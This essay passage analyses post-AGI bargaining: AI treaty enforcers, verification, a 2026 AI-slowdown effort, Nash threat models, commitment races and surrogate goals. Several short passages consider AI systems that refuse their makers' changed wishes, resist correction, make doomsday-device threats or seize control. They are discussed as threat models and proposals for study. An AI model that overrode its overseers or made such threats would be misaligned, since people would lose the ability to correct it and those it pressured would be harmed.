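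Advanced AI might provide such an institution between great powers, which have no court above them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could make contracts "iron-clad". Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a government could do this for a constitution. The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and pursue the goal of enforcing it. It would then give the AGI enough power to do so, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution. It would also store copies of the AGI in several places so that no one could destroy them all. If the working version changed as it learned, officials could reload the original and check whether the two still agreed.

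Two countries could protect a treaty in the same way if each could verify that all the military and police AI on both sides was loyal to the treaty. They could also build an enforcer together, such as a neutral force controlled by AI systems that uphold the treaty. Or each could bind itself: in one version that Forethought considers, a country installs an AI system that would damage the country's own assets if its leaders broke the deal. A group could also use such a system to make a threat believable.

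AI could also make smaller deals cheaper to enforce. The British research agency ARIA is planning work on this, and in its programme thesis Obadia (2026) envisages AI agents that negotiate and verify agreements for people. When an agreement is between programs, each side can also read the other's program before it commits. Suppose one program controls Ash's payments and another controls Birch's excavators. Birch can check that Ash's program will pay for as long as the excavators stand idle, and Ash can check that Birch's program will keep them idle for as long as the payments arrive. If nobody can replace the programs, neither group has to guess what the other intends.

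With a reliable enforcer, the contest over the rule would also end peacefully. The two sides could agree on 1.4 and 0.6, and the enforcer would hold the rising side to its 0.6 in the second period, when it could otherwise demand 0.9.

### Who controls the enforcer?

This answer depends on what makes the shares secure. A police force might protect them, or defence might have become much easier than attack, which Forethought mentions as one way a balance of power could last indefinitely. In the second case, nobody could make Birch pay a fine for breaking the deal, because the defences that stop thieves would also stop an enforcer. The most Ash could do is stop paying Birch.

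Some proposals would therefore make each side easier to hurt. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty so that neither could attack without fearing retaliation. Forethought suggests that great powers might similarly want to preserve the ability to disable each other's AI, an idea that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues developed in 2025 as "mutual assured AI malfunction". Such an arrangement would discourage cheating by making both sides' shares less secure, which is a serious problem for an argument that starts from secure shares.

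A joint enforcer would avoid this, but one strong enough to hold great powers to their word would also be strong enough to rule them. Forethought notes that capturing such a force would become the most valuable prize in politics, which is one reason nobody has built a world police force. Forethought hopes AI could change this, because both sides could design the system together, inspect its motives and make it resistant to tampering. Even so, somebody would have to supply its electricity, replace its chips and approve its updates, and any group that could do these things alone would have power over it. Locking the system against all changes would also prevent anyone from correcting its mistakes.

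An enforcer also needs a different kind of alignment from the one the bargaining reply assumes. If Birch's leaders change their minds and want to mine, an intent-aligned system will help them, but an enforcer has to refuse. People could therefore succeed in building faithful assistants and still not have a system that holds its makers to a promise they regret.

The parties must also trust each other while they build the enforcer, because it can't protect them yet. Each could use that time to race ahead, and if they made the deal early in a period of rapid AI progress, they would be relying on untested tools. In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), a reader called OscarD proposed that the United States and China jointly build a single superintelligence that gives weight to both countries' values and decides how to use the resources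 of space. Neither country could then break the deal, because neither would control those resources separately. But each would have given up its separate share, which was supposed to be enough as long as the countries could bargain. Another reader, Michael Dickens, would rather the two countries agreed not to build superintelligence until people broadly agreed that they knew how to do it safely. The countries would have to enforce that agreement without superintelligent help.

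### What can the parties verify?

Forethought lists three conditions for a deal between great powers that relies on retaliation against small breaches. Each side must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities, a single breach must not be decisive, and both sides must care enough about the future. Nuclear arms treaties came close to meeting the first condition because satellites and inspectors could count missiles. AI may be harder to monitor, and Forethought warns that a country might secretly assemble what it needs to break away.

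Reading a program doesn't fully solve this problem. Ash can inspect the program that Birch says controls its excavators, but it also needs to know that Birch is really running that program and has no other excavators. Inspectors checking a whole country would have to account for every military AI system, including any hidden ones. They would also have to tell from a system's internal workings what it would do in new situations. Forethought thinks future advances could make this possible in principle. Until then, parties can still make deals about things that are easy to see, such as excavators on the near side of the Moon, which are much easier to find than copies of an AI model.

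### Binding the future

An AGI could keep enforcing a treaty long after its signatories have died. Ash and Birch need this if their agreement is meant to protect the Moon permanently, but their descendants would inherit a bargain they never accepted. Permanent deals also use up influence that could otherwise have stayed flexible.

People can make serious mistakes when they trade away something unfamiliar. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with very high inflation and knowing little about shares, sold their vouchers almost at once for very little. Forethought cites this as a warning about early deals over future resources, and suggests capping how much of their future share people can commit.

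Shorter deals let the parties revise the terms sooner as they learn more. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if everyone knows when a deal will end, each side may spend the years before then building up its strength for the next negotiation. Without an enforcer, the deal may not last that long. If the Moon agreement ends after 50 years, Birch has nothing to lose by mining in the last year, so Ash won't pay for that year. Birch then has nothing to lose by mining in the 49th year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

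### Cases nobody foresaw

No contract can cover every case. Ash and Birch might ban mining and then find that Birch wants to cover the near side with solar panels. If the enforcer applies the exact words of the ban, Birch can spoil the view without breaking the agreement, but if it applies the ban's purpose, someone has to decide what that purpose was.

Forethought's idea of reloading an original AGI would help with questions about what the founders meant, much as if judges could consult the framers of the American constitution, but it would help less with questions the founders never considered. In a comment on Forethought and finm's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that parties could agree on general principles of exchange and leave wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. That would make a deal more adaptable, but the parties would be trusting the future interpreter to decide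 most of its terms, so each would care a great deal about who trained the interpreter and on what.

Parties could also let a future AI model cancel a deal if it judged that they had badly misunderstood the terms when they signed. This would protect people from foolish bargains, but it would also weaken sound ones, because any party whose bet turned out badly would have a reason to claim it had never understood the terms.

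### The attempt to slow AI development in 2026

AI companies faced a commitment problem in 2026. Several of their leaders said they wanted slower development, but a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

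Such statements committed nobody. Fearon shows that a rival may learn nothing from an announcement that requires no sacrifice, because if saying something brings an advantage, everyone will say it whatever they intend to do. A company could endorse a slowdown whether it planned to slow down or hoped that only its rivals would.

A contract between the companies might have been more convincing, because courts normally make such promises credible, but competition law stood in the way. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman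 had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

In November, Amodei proposed a law instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use regulation for their own benefit. If Sacks is right, support for the plan is weak evidence that a company is willing to make sacrifices, because the rules might hurt smaller competitors more.

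A law would solve much of the problem between American companies. It would bind even those that had never agreed to slow down, and the evaluators could report on what each company was doing. But Acemoglu's problem would remain with the government, because nobody can hold it to its promise. A later Congress could repeal the law, and officials could decline to use their power to block training, particularly if they wanted the resulting model for themselves.

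An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers either. If they were only a few months behind, each wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of the American lead. Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026) quotes the president as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. China would have reason to be cautious too, because an agreement that slowed both countries equally could preserve the American lead until the United States was strong enough to demand better terms.

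A treaty could start with short, matching delays in AI development, so that either country could resume if it caught the other cheating. Each would still need to detect the other's large training runs before they produced a decisive advantage. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed in 2025 that the major powers develop frontier AI jointly, which would let each see what the shared project was building. They would still have to make sure that no country was running a second project in secret.

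## What happens when one side can better afford no deal, or can threaten the other?

A reliable enforcer would hold Ash and Birch to whatever they agreed, even if one accepted bad terms because it had no good alternative. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the two groups gain equally from the Moon deal, but they start from different fallbacks, which can matter more than the gains.

Suppose Ash and Birch could produce 100 units a year if all their machines followed one technical standard. Without a standard, Ash would produce 40 units and Birch 10. Agreement adds 50 units, so if the groups can divide the output as they like, the Nash solution gives each its fallback plus 25. Ash gets 65 and Birch gets 35. In general:

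Ash's result = (total + Ash's fallback − Birch's fallback) ÷ 2

If Ash finds a way to produce one more unit alone, its result rises by half a unit and Birch's falls by half, even though the groups reach a deal and Ash never works alone. Ash would gain just as much if Birch's fallback fell by one unit. A group can therefore get better terms by becoming more self-sufficient or by making no deal worse for the other side.

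### Default rules, wealth and patience

Fallbacks often depend on an earlier rule. Suppose an existing standard gives Ash 70 of the 100 units and stays in force until both groups agree to change it. Ash can keep its 70 by refusing every change. If the standard instead expires on a fixed date, the groups return to fallbacks of 40 and 10, and Ash can expect only 65 from a new deal, so the expiry date shifts 5 units to Birch without any threat.

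Poverty also weakens a group's position, because failing to reach a deal would hurt a poor group more. Suppose a rich group and a poor one can share 10 units if they agree. The rich group values every unit equally. The poor group owns only 2 units and values each doubling of its holdings equally, so the first few extra units matter most to it. The Nash solution gives the poor group about 3.8 units and the rich group 6.2. If the poor group had started with 100 units, it would have got about 4.9.

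Patience matters for a similar reason. Ariel Rubinstein modelled it in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a surplus. Whoever receives an offer can accept it, or reject it and make a counter-offer one round later. Each party has a discount factor, which is the same δ as in the yearly Moon payments but covers one round instead of one year. If both parties know each other's discount factors and reason correctly, the one that proposes first gets this fraction of the surplus:

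(1 − δ₂) ÷ (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If the first proposer's discount factor (δ₁) is 0.9 and the other party's (δ₂) is 0.8, the first proposer gets 0.2 ÷ 0.28, or about 71%.

If the less patient party rejects the offer, it can propose a split in the next round. But it has to leave the patient party about 64%, because that party could wait another round and get 71%, which is worth 0.9 × 71% to it now. The less patient party would therefore keep about 36% after a delay, which is worth only 0.8 × 36%, or 29%, today. So the patient party can offer 29% at the start and the other accepts, which means the split depends on how much each would lose by waiting, even though neither waits.

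If Ash were the patient side and made the first offer, it would pay Birch about 22.9 units for an unmined Moon instead of 25. Making the first offer helps a little, giving the less patient party 36% instead of 29%. This advantage disappears if the parties can exchange offers very quickly, as AI systems could, but the advantage of patience remains. If the discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 apply to a year and offers take seconds, the patient party gets about 68% whoever makes the first offer.

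A government that faces an election next spring may not be able to wait as long as a company with large savings. People also have to eat and will eventually die, so a group whose members depend on a settlement could do badly against one whose machines can sit idle for decades.

### When states and firms no longer need workers

Governments and employers have so far depended on human work. If AI weakens that dependence, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, citizens will lose bargaining power.

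Suppose a government and its citizens produce 100 units a year together. If the citizens stopped working for the government, its machines could produce 20 units, and the citizens could produce 10 on their own. By the formula above, the government gets 55 and the citizens get 45. Each side would lose 35 units in a strike, so the government has a good reason to listen to the citizens.

Now suppose automation doubles output to 200. The government's machines could produce 190 of this without the citizens, who could still produce 10 on their own. Cooperation adds nothing, so the government keeps 190 and the citizens get 10. Output has doubled, but the citizens have lost more than three-quarters of their income, and the government would lose nothing if they went on strike. The example overstates the citizens' bargaining power by treating them as a single bargainer, since real workers have to organise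 before they can strike.

The bargaining reply assumes that people keep a secure share of resources, and that share changes this result. If all the machines together produce 200 units and the citizens own 40% of the machines, the citizens' income is 80, well above the 45 they earned from work. Their capital income therefore more than replaces their wages for anything they can buy for themselves.

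Owning machines gives citizens much less power to force a change in the law than working did. Suppose their machines earn 80 units and the government takes a tenth. If the citizens switched the machines off in protest, the government would lose 8 units and they would lose 72. Workers could often do damage far out of proportion to their numbers, because a few dockers or power engineers could stop everyone else's production. Owners have no such power if their machines do the same job as other people's. Citizens who could previously demand a law would now have to offer the government part of their income in return for it.

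Their ownership may also have been safer when the government needed them. Workers can slow down, emigrate or rebel if a ruler robs them, whereas a machine may work just as well for whoever seizes it. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful, and applies three familiar economic arguments to a misaligned superintelligence: rulers compete for people who can leave, a ruler who takes a share of everything produced loses income by ruining the producers, and trading on credit requires trust. In Thompson's simple model, even a superintelligence that tries to acquire as much as it can does not take everything, under conditions that Thompson calls surprisingly weak.

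These arguments are strongest when the weaker side has something that the stronger side wants and can't seize. They seem less reassuring if the weaker side's main asset is machines that would run just as well under new ownership. A ruler who stops short of taking everything might still take half, and the bargaining reply depends on the whole share being secure.

### Nash's model of threats

So far, neither side has tried to make the other's fallback worse, but Nash's 1953 model of threats allows this. As *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes it, each party first chooses a threat. Once both know the threats, each makes a demand. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise, they carry out their threats.

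Many pairs of demands would be stable, because if Birch insists on a payment of 28, Ash can do no better than accept it, and the same is true of 22. Nash singled out one pair by supposing that the parties are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. As this doubt shrinks towards zero, only the Nash bargaining solution remains, with the disagreement point set by the threats.

Each party therefore chooses its threat based on how it will affect the deal. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes the result as an equilibrium in which neither party could get a better bargain by changing its threat. Nash proved that there is always exactly one such threat point when there are two parties.

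Suppose Birch can inflict 12 units of damage on Ash but would lose 2 units itself. It threatens to do this and mine the Moon unless Ash agrees to its terms. The disagreement point moves from zero for both groups to −12 for Ash and −2 for Birch. The groups can still gain 10 units between them by leaving the Moon unmined, and they also avoid 14 units of losses. They split the total improvement of 24 equally, so Ash rises from −12 to 0 and Birch from −2 to 10.

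| What Birch can do if talks fail | Ash's payment | Ash's gain | Birch's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine the Moon | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Mine, and inflict 12 on Ash at a cost of 2 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Mine, and inflict 16 on Ash at a cost of 2 | 32 | −2 | 12 |

With 16 units of damage, Ash ends up at −2. It would have been better off if the groups had never negotiated and Birch had mined the Moon. The deal is a Pareto improvement over carrying out the threat, but not over the peaceful situation before it. So bargaining can leave a group worse off even when every deal succeeds and both sides keep every promise.

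A threat moves the terms by half the difference between the damage it would do and what the threatening group would lose by carrying it out. Birch would gain nothing by threatening 12 units of damage if it would lose 12 itself. If Ash could also do 12 units of damage and lose only 2, the two threats would cancel out and the payment would return to 25. Both groups would then have a reason to look for a worse threat. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* points out that under such rules, someone who discovers a free way to do $1,000 of harm can demand $500 for not using it.

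Ash might doubt that Birch would give up 2 units just to hurt it. Nash's model rules out this doubt by requiring the parties to carry out their threats. Outside the model, the AI systems that enforce deals could also enforce threats.

### When the reckless side has the advantage

The value of a threat depends on how much harm a group can do and how much it must give up to do it, not on its share of resources, so a small group with a powerful weapon can have great bargaining power. Christiano considered the extreme case of a minority with 1% of the world's resources threatening to destroy the world.

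Suppose the world is worth 100 units, which the two sides can divide however they like. Without threats, the majority keeps its 99. If the minority can credibly threaten to destroy everything, the disagreement point is zero for both sides, and the Nash solution gives them 50 each. Even if the majority could also destroy the world, the same threat wouldn't help it, because it would lose 99 units to deprive the minority of 1.

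This is an example of what Christiano called value-sensitive bargaining, in which the result depends on what the parties care about as well as on what they own. Wei Dai designed a game that shows how this can happen even if both players have identical weapons. One player mostly wants to avoid disaster, while the other cares only about winning.

| Result | Worth to the careful player | Worth to the single-minded player |
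|---|---|---|
| The careful player wins | 3 | 0 |
| The single-minded player wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

The careful player goes first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Whoever presses the button has a 60% chance of winning, and there is a 40% chance that both players lose. If the careful player passes, the single-minded player gets the same choices. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

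The single-minded player would press the button, because a 60% chance of winning is worth 1.8 and a 50% chance is worth only 1.5. The careful player can predict this, and so would expect 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, from passing and 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, from pressing. Surrendering guarantees 2, so the careful player surrenders immediately. Although neither player presses a button, the careful player gets 2 and the single-minded player gets 3, compared with the 2.5 and 1.5 they could have expected without buttons.

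The symmetry argument fails here because, unlike in Taylor's theorem, the players aren't dividing a fixed prize. Their payoffs add up to 3, 5 or 0, depending on the result. The careful player could copy the other's willingness to press the button, but would then get only 1.8.

Defenders of strategy-stealing reply that for people who care mainly about the very long run, the amount to be won is nearly fixed, because most conflicts on Earth would leave the distant stars intact. That may be true of ordinary competition, but a large enough war could destroy much of what the sides are competing for. A side that minds this less can use the threat of war to its advantage, even if no war happens.

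### What if groups carry out their threats?

If Ash gives in as soon as Birch threatens it, resources change hands but none are destroyed. But threats can fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If each does this before seeing what the other has done, the demands total 120% and neither successor can back down.

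Forethought worries that even rare failures of this kind could cancel the gains from moral trade. In its example, Bob cares a lot about animal mistreatment and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob is likely to think the world would be better if Alice had never been there.

Carrying out threats could do damage out of proportion to the resources spent on it. Suppose groups spend 99% of the world's resources on things that Bob considers good and 1% on carrying out threats. If Bob thinks the harm from one unit of resources cancels out the good from 100 units, the total is 99 − 100, or −1, and he would regard the whole future as slightly worse than nothing. This could happen because Bob gives suffering special weight, or because terrible things take fewer resources to produce than equally wonderful ones.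 Some moral views also limit how good the future can be but not how bad it can be, so on those views further wealth can't make up for the harm.

People with good values who give in to threats but refuse to make their own might also lose most of their resources, even if no one carries out a threat. Forethought concludes that preventing destructive threats would be worth considerable sacrifice. It has not studied the problem closely, and public research is scarce, partly because writing about threats might encourage people to make them.

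### Refusing to give in

The simplest defence is to refuse any demand backed by a threat. If Birch knows that Ash will do this, it gains nothing by threatening, and it would lose 2 units by carrying the threat out. But this works only if Birch learns that Ash will refuse, and believes it, before committing itself.

Suppose Birch has already demanded 30 units and Ash can't tell whether it is bluffing. If Ash complies, it gains nothing. If it refuses and Birch backs down, they make the ordinary deal and Ash gains 5. If it refuses and Birch attacks, Ash loses 12. On average, refusing is better for Ash only if the chance of an attack is below 5/17, or about 29%. Ash could have other reasons to refuse, such as discouraging future threats, but a group that wants to avoid disaster above all else may find even a much lower risk unacceptable.

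Both groups could therefore race to commit first, Ash to refusing and Birch to attacking. A group could try to avoid a clash by promising to withdraw its demand if the other side had made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that others could exploit such a promise by committing to high demands.

### Outlawing threats

Most countries treat extortion as a crime, and groups could agree to ban it among themselves. But in the example with 12 units of damage, being able to threaten Ash is worth 5 units to Birch. Birch would want at least that much before it accepted a ban, so Ash might have to give Birch as much for the ban as it would lose to the threat. Forethought doubts that all the parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would be stable.

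The law would also have to define what counts as a threat. Bob complained that the world was worse with Alice in it than it would have been without her. By that test, even the original Moon deal is extortion, because Ash pays 25 units for an unmined Moon that Ash would have had for free if Birch didn't exist.

A more promising test is whether Birch would do the same thing without any hope of payment. It would still dig the mine, which is worth 20 units, but it wouldn't spend 2 units to hurt Ash. This test allows the Moon deal and forbids the attack. But outsiders would have to find out what Birch would have done otherwise, which is the problem of counterfactual trust that Ord found in moral trades. The test could also forbid most strikes, because workers usually strike only to get a better offer. A broad ban on threats might then take away the leverage that ordinary people still had.

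### Bargaining rules that give threats less weight

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* applies a similar test to the rule for dividing the surplus. It proposes that the parties accept a disagreement point only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that each party's fallback is the best response to the other's if talks fail. Birch's attack doesn't qualify, because once talks failed, Birch would do better to mine and save the 2 units. The disagreement point therefore returns to zero, and Ash pays 25.

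The post presents this as a partial solution. There may be many equilibria, and the parties would still have to agree on which one to use. It is also unclear how to apply the rule to more than two parties, since what any coalition could get alone depends on whether the others unite against it. A reader objected that agents would also have a reason to change their preferences before the talks began. If Birch's leaders trained their AI system to enjoy hurting Ash, an attack could become its genuine best response.

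A rule that ignores threats can also discourage production. Once a baker has baked a loaf that only one customer wants, the baker gains nothing by throwing it away. If the rule therefore treats the baker's refusal to sell as a threat and ignores it, the customer might get the loaf for a cent, and the baker will have no reason to bake another.

Ray and Vohra (2024) study threats by coalitions, where several parties might leave the negotiation together. In their solution, such a threat only sets a minimum that the deal must give the coalition. Suppose three groups can share 90 units, and each would get nothing alone. They take 30 each. If two of them could leave and make 50 units together, the split stays the same, because the deal already gives them 60. If they could make 70, the deal must give them at least that, so they get 35 each and the third group gets 20. The solution keeps exaggerated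 alternatives from affecting the terms, but it suits threats to leave better than threats to cause harm.

Groups would also have to accept these rules. Birch has no reason to accept a rule under which it gains 5 units if it expects to gain 10 by making threats.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a less ambitious approach than asking the parties to agree on fair terms. They looked for changes that would make conflict less destructive whatever terms the parties demanded. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off as before, however they would originally have bargained.

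For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war. Neither has to make a concession beforehand, and both avoid the losses from fighting, but they do need to agree on the odds.

Tobias Baumann described a way to apply the same principle to threats in 2018, called *surrogate goals*. Ash could let an AI system negotiate for it and give the system an extra goal that doesn't matter to anyone else, such as preserving a certain plaque. The system would give the plaque slightly more weight than Ash's real interests, so threatening the plaque would work just as well for Birch as threatening those interests. If breaking the plaque were easier for Birch than attacking Ash, Birch would prefer to threaten the plaque. If the talks failed, Birch would break the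 plaque and Ash would lose nothing that its members cared about.

If the talks succeeded, though, Ash would still give up 30 units. This kind of safe Pareto improvement is designed to leave bargaining power unchanged, because Birch would otherwise have no reason to accept it. It could prevent much of the destruction that Forethought fears, but not the loss of resources to extortion.

Surrogate goals also require Birch to verify how Ash's system makes decisions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that are easier to check, because anyone watching the parties' actions can see whether they kept them. In one version, the parties play a *token game*. They agree beforehand what they will really do for each combination of moves, and then each writes a move on a piece of paper.

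*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments to this scheme. One of its examples is a version of Chicken, a game in which two sides head for a collision and each can dare or swerve. In this version, the second side can also concede, which gives the first side 8 units and the second side nothing. The second side would never choose to concede, because swerving is always better for it, but an agreement can use the 8 units.

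| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first side writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second side really concedes, and the first pays it 3 of the 8 units. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with about a 42% chance of a real collision, and otherwise both swerve.

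Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the two games pose the same strategic problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that people would play both games in the same way, and that options nobody would rationally choose, such as conceding, don't affect how people play. If both assumptions hold, each side does at least as well in the token game as it would have in the original, however the two sides would have played it. But the agreement has to keep some risk of a collision, because removing it entirely would give both sides more reason to dare.

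The parties can avoid even this remaining damage with an outsider's help. In another version of Chicken, the two sides lose 18 units in total if they collide and gain 6 in total otherwise. They promise never to actually collide. If both write "dare", they instead pay 24 units to whoever holds a contract, which leaves them as badly off as a collision would have. They sell this contract in advance and share the proceeds. A buyer who thinks each side has a one-in-six chance of writing "dare" should be willing to pay up to 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit.

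If a bargain includes every group in the world, there is no outsider to buy the contract. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that two sets of parties with separate disputes could promise their payments to each other. Neither set would then need to estimate how likely the other's dispute was to go badly.

### Would the parties use them?

There may be many safe Pareto improvements, and each side will prefer the ones that benefit it most. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds on random two-player games, with 50,000 games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Payments made token-game improvements considerably more common and more valuable. But payments also let one side gain at the other's expense, which tended to make it harder to choose between the available improvements and partly brought back the original bargaining problem.

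*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution for AI systems that can read each other's programs. In its example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting in one of three slots. One employer values the slots at 3, 1 and 1, and the other values them at 1, 3 and 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing. Each assistant might insist on its employer's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

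DiGiovanni and colleagues would have each assistant keep its original demand but add a list of alternatives that it will accept if the demands clash. The assistants then choose an option that appears on both lists. Each assistant can safely list the third slot, because that gives the other employer only 1, which is what the other employer would have got by giving way at the start, so the other employer gains nothing by holding out. If an assistant listed something better for the other side, the other side would have a reason to hold out.

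Under certain assumptions, each party then gets at least as much as it would in its least favourite efficient outcome. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* illustrates this with two countries that dispute a territory worth 100 units and would each lose 50 in a war. If both demand everything, they avoid the war, but the guarantee allows an outcome in which neither gains anything from the territory. The parties may do no better than if each had given in completely, which could be very bad for a party facing an extortionist.

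The guarantee also depends on the parties choosing their programs independently, so neither can announce a demand first and force the other to respond. Each party must know the other's options and preferences and be certain that the program it reads is the one the other is using. Each must also believe that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this belief reasonable, because a party gains nothing by punishing the other for offering a harmless alternative.

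The Center on Long-Term Risk is less sure that these assumptions will hold. A party might make higher demands because conflict has become less harmful to it, much as a driver might take more risks after buying insurance. The other side could protect itself by taking part only if the party would have made the same demands without its participation, but it would have to verify what the party would have done in a situation that never arose. Parties that refuse to take part might also bargain more aggressively against those that do. The Center also found that the final program DiGiovanni and colleagues proposed offers its fallback even to parties that have raised their demands, which leaves it open to exploitation. The Center thinks making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but has not yet confirmed it formally.

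AI developers could also rule out safe Pareto improvements by accident. For example, a developer might, as a precaution, forbid its system from changing its goals without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements, but that this isn't certain enough for people to stop worrying about it. An improvement might also achieve little. In the Center's own example, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a half share for its values, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they might agree that if their demands clash, each will try to seize control without using such a device. Both would prefer that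 to the end of the world, but the loser could still be left with nothing.

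## Which values cannot be bought or compromised?

A threat can mean that Ash has to offer Birch 30 units instead of 25 to leave the Moon unmined, but Birch will still accept a large enough offer. If Birch's members believed they had a sacred duty to mine the near side, they might refuse 250 units just as they would refuse 25. A deal can also fail because people object to how others live in private, because two groups want exactly opposite things, or because those with the most at stake own nothing they could offer.

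### Offers that offend

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls weighing a sacred value against money or convenience a *taboo trade-off*. A *tragic trade-off* is a choice between two sacred values.

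Researchers asked 228 people to judge a hospital director. In one version, the director could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on hospital equipment and salaries. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged about 1.5 if the director quickly chose Johnny, 3.4 if he chose Johnny after long thought, and 5.7 if he chose the hospital after long thought. In another version, the director had one liver and two dying boys. People were then less outraged if he thought for a long time (3.2) than if he decided quickly (4.4).

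A leader of Birch who considers Ash's offer could therefore lose followers, even after rejecting it. Nash's and Coase's models leave out this risk, because in them an offer does no harm until someone accepts it. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, connect the offence to relationships. People dislike being asked what their children, their friendships or their loyalty to their country are worth in money, because naming a price for a friendship, for example, shows that it was weak.

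### Settlers, refugees and students

Hospital directors in a questionnaire are a long way from a real conflict. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They presented hypothetical peace deals that asked for a painful concession. A random third of each sample saw only the basic deal, another third saw it with an added benefit, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each sample judged two such deals, including these:

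| Who was asked | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel leaves 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
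| Students | Palestinians recognise a sacred Jewish right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises |

Almost everyone disliked the basic deals, but some also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify the concession. Ginges and colleagues called them moral absolutists. These absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees.

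The added benefit reduced anger and support for violence among the other participants, as an economist would expect, but increased both among the absolutists. This happened whether the benefit was money or a life free from war and terrorism.

Symbolic concessions worked better, reducing anger among absolutists in all three samples and support for violence among the settlers and refugees. The odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust fell by nearly half, and the odds that a settler would strongly support a violent response fell by three-quarters. These concessions added little or nothing of material value. Under the settlers' deal, for example, Israel would take in no refugees, so the Palestinians were giving up a claim that the deal already ruled out. Participants also did not think the concessions made peace more likely to last.

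Random assignment makes it fairly clear that the offers caused these differences. But the surveys measured what people said about imaginary deals, and anger in an interview may not predict how someone responds to a real treaty.

### Is refusal a bargaining stance?

Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, mention the Lakota Sioux, who have turned down hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills because they regard the land as part of who they are. Many policymakers suspect that such values are only "pseudo-sacred", since nobody can devote unlimited time and money to any one thing, and that people who refuse to compromise are holding out for a high price. Atran and Axelrod answer that one can always say afterwards that people were holding out for something better, such as glory, but that this predicts nothing.

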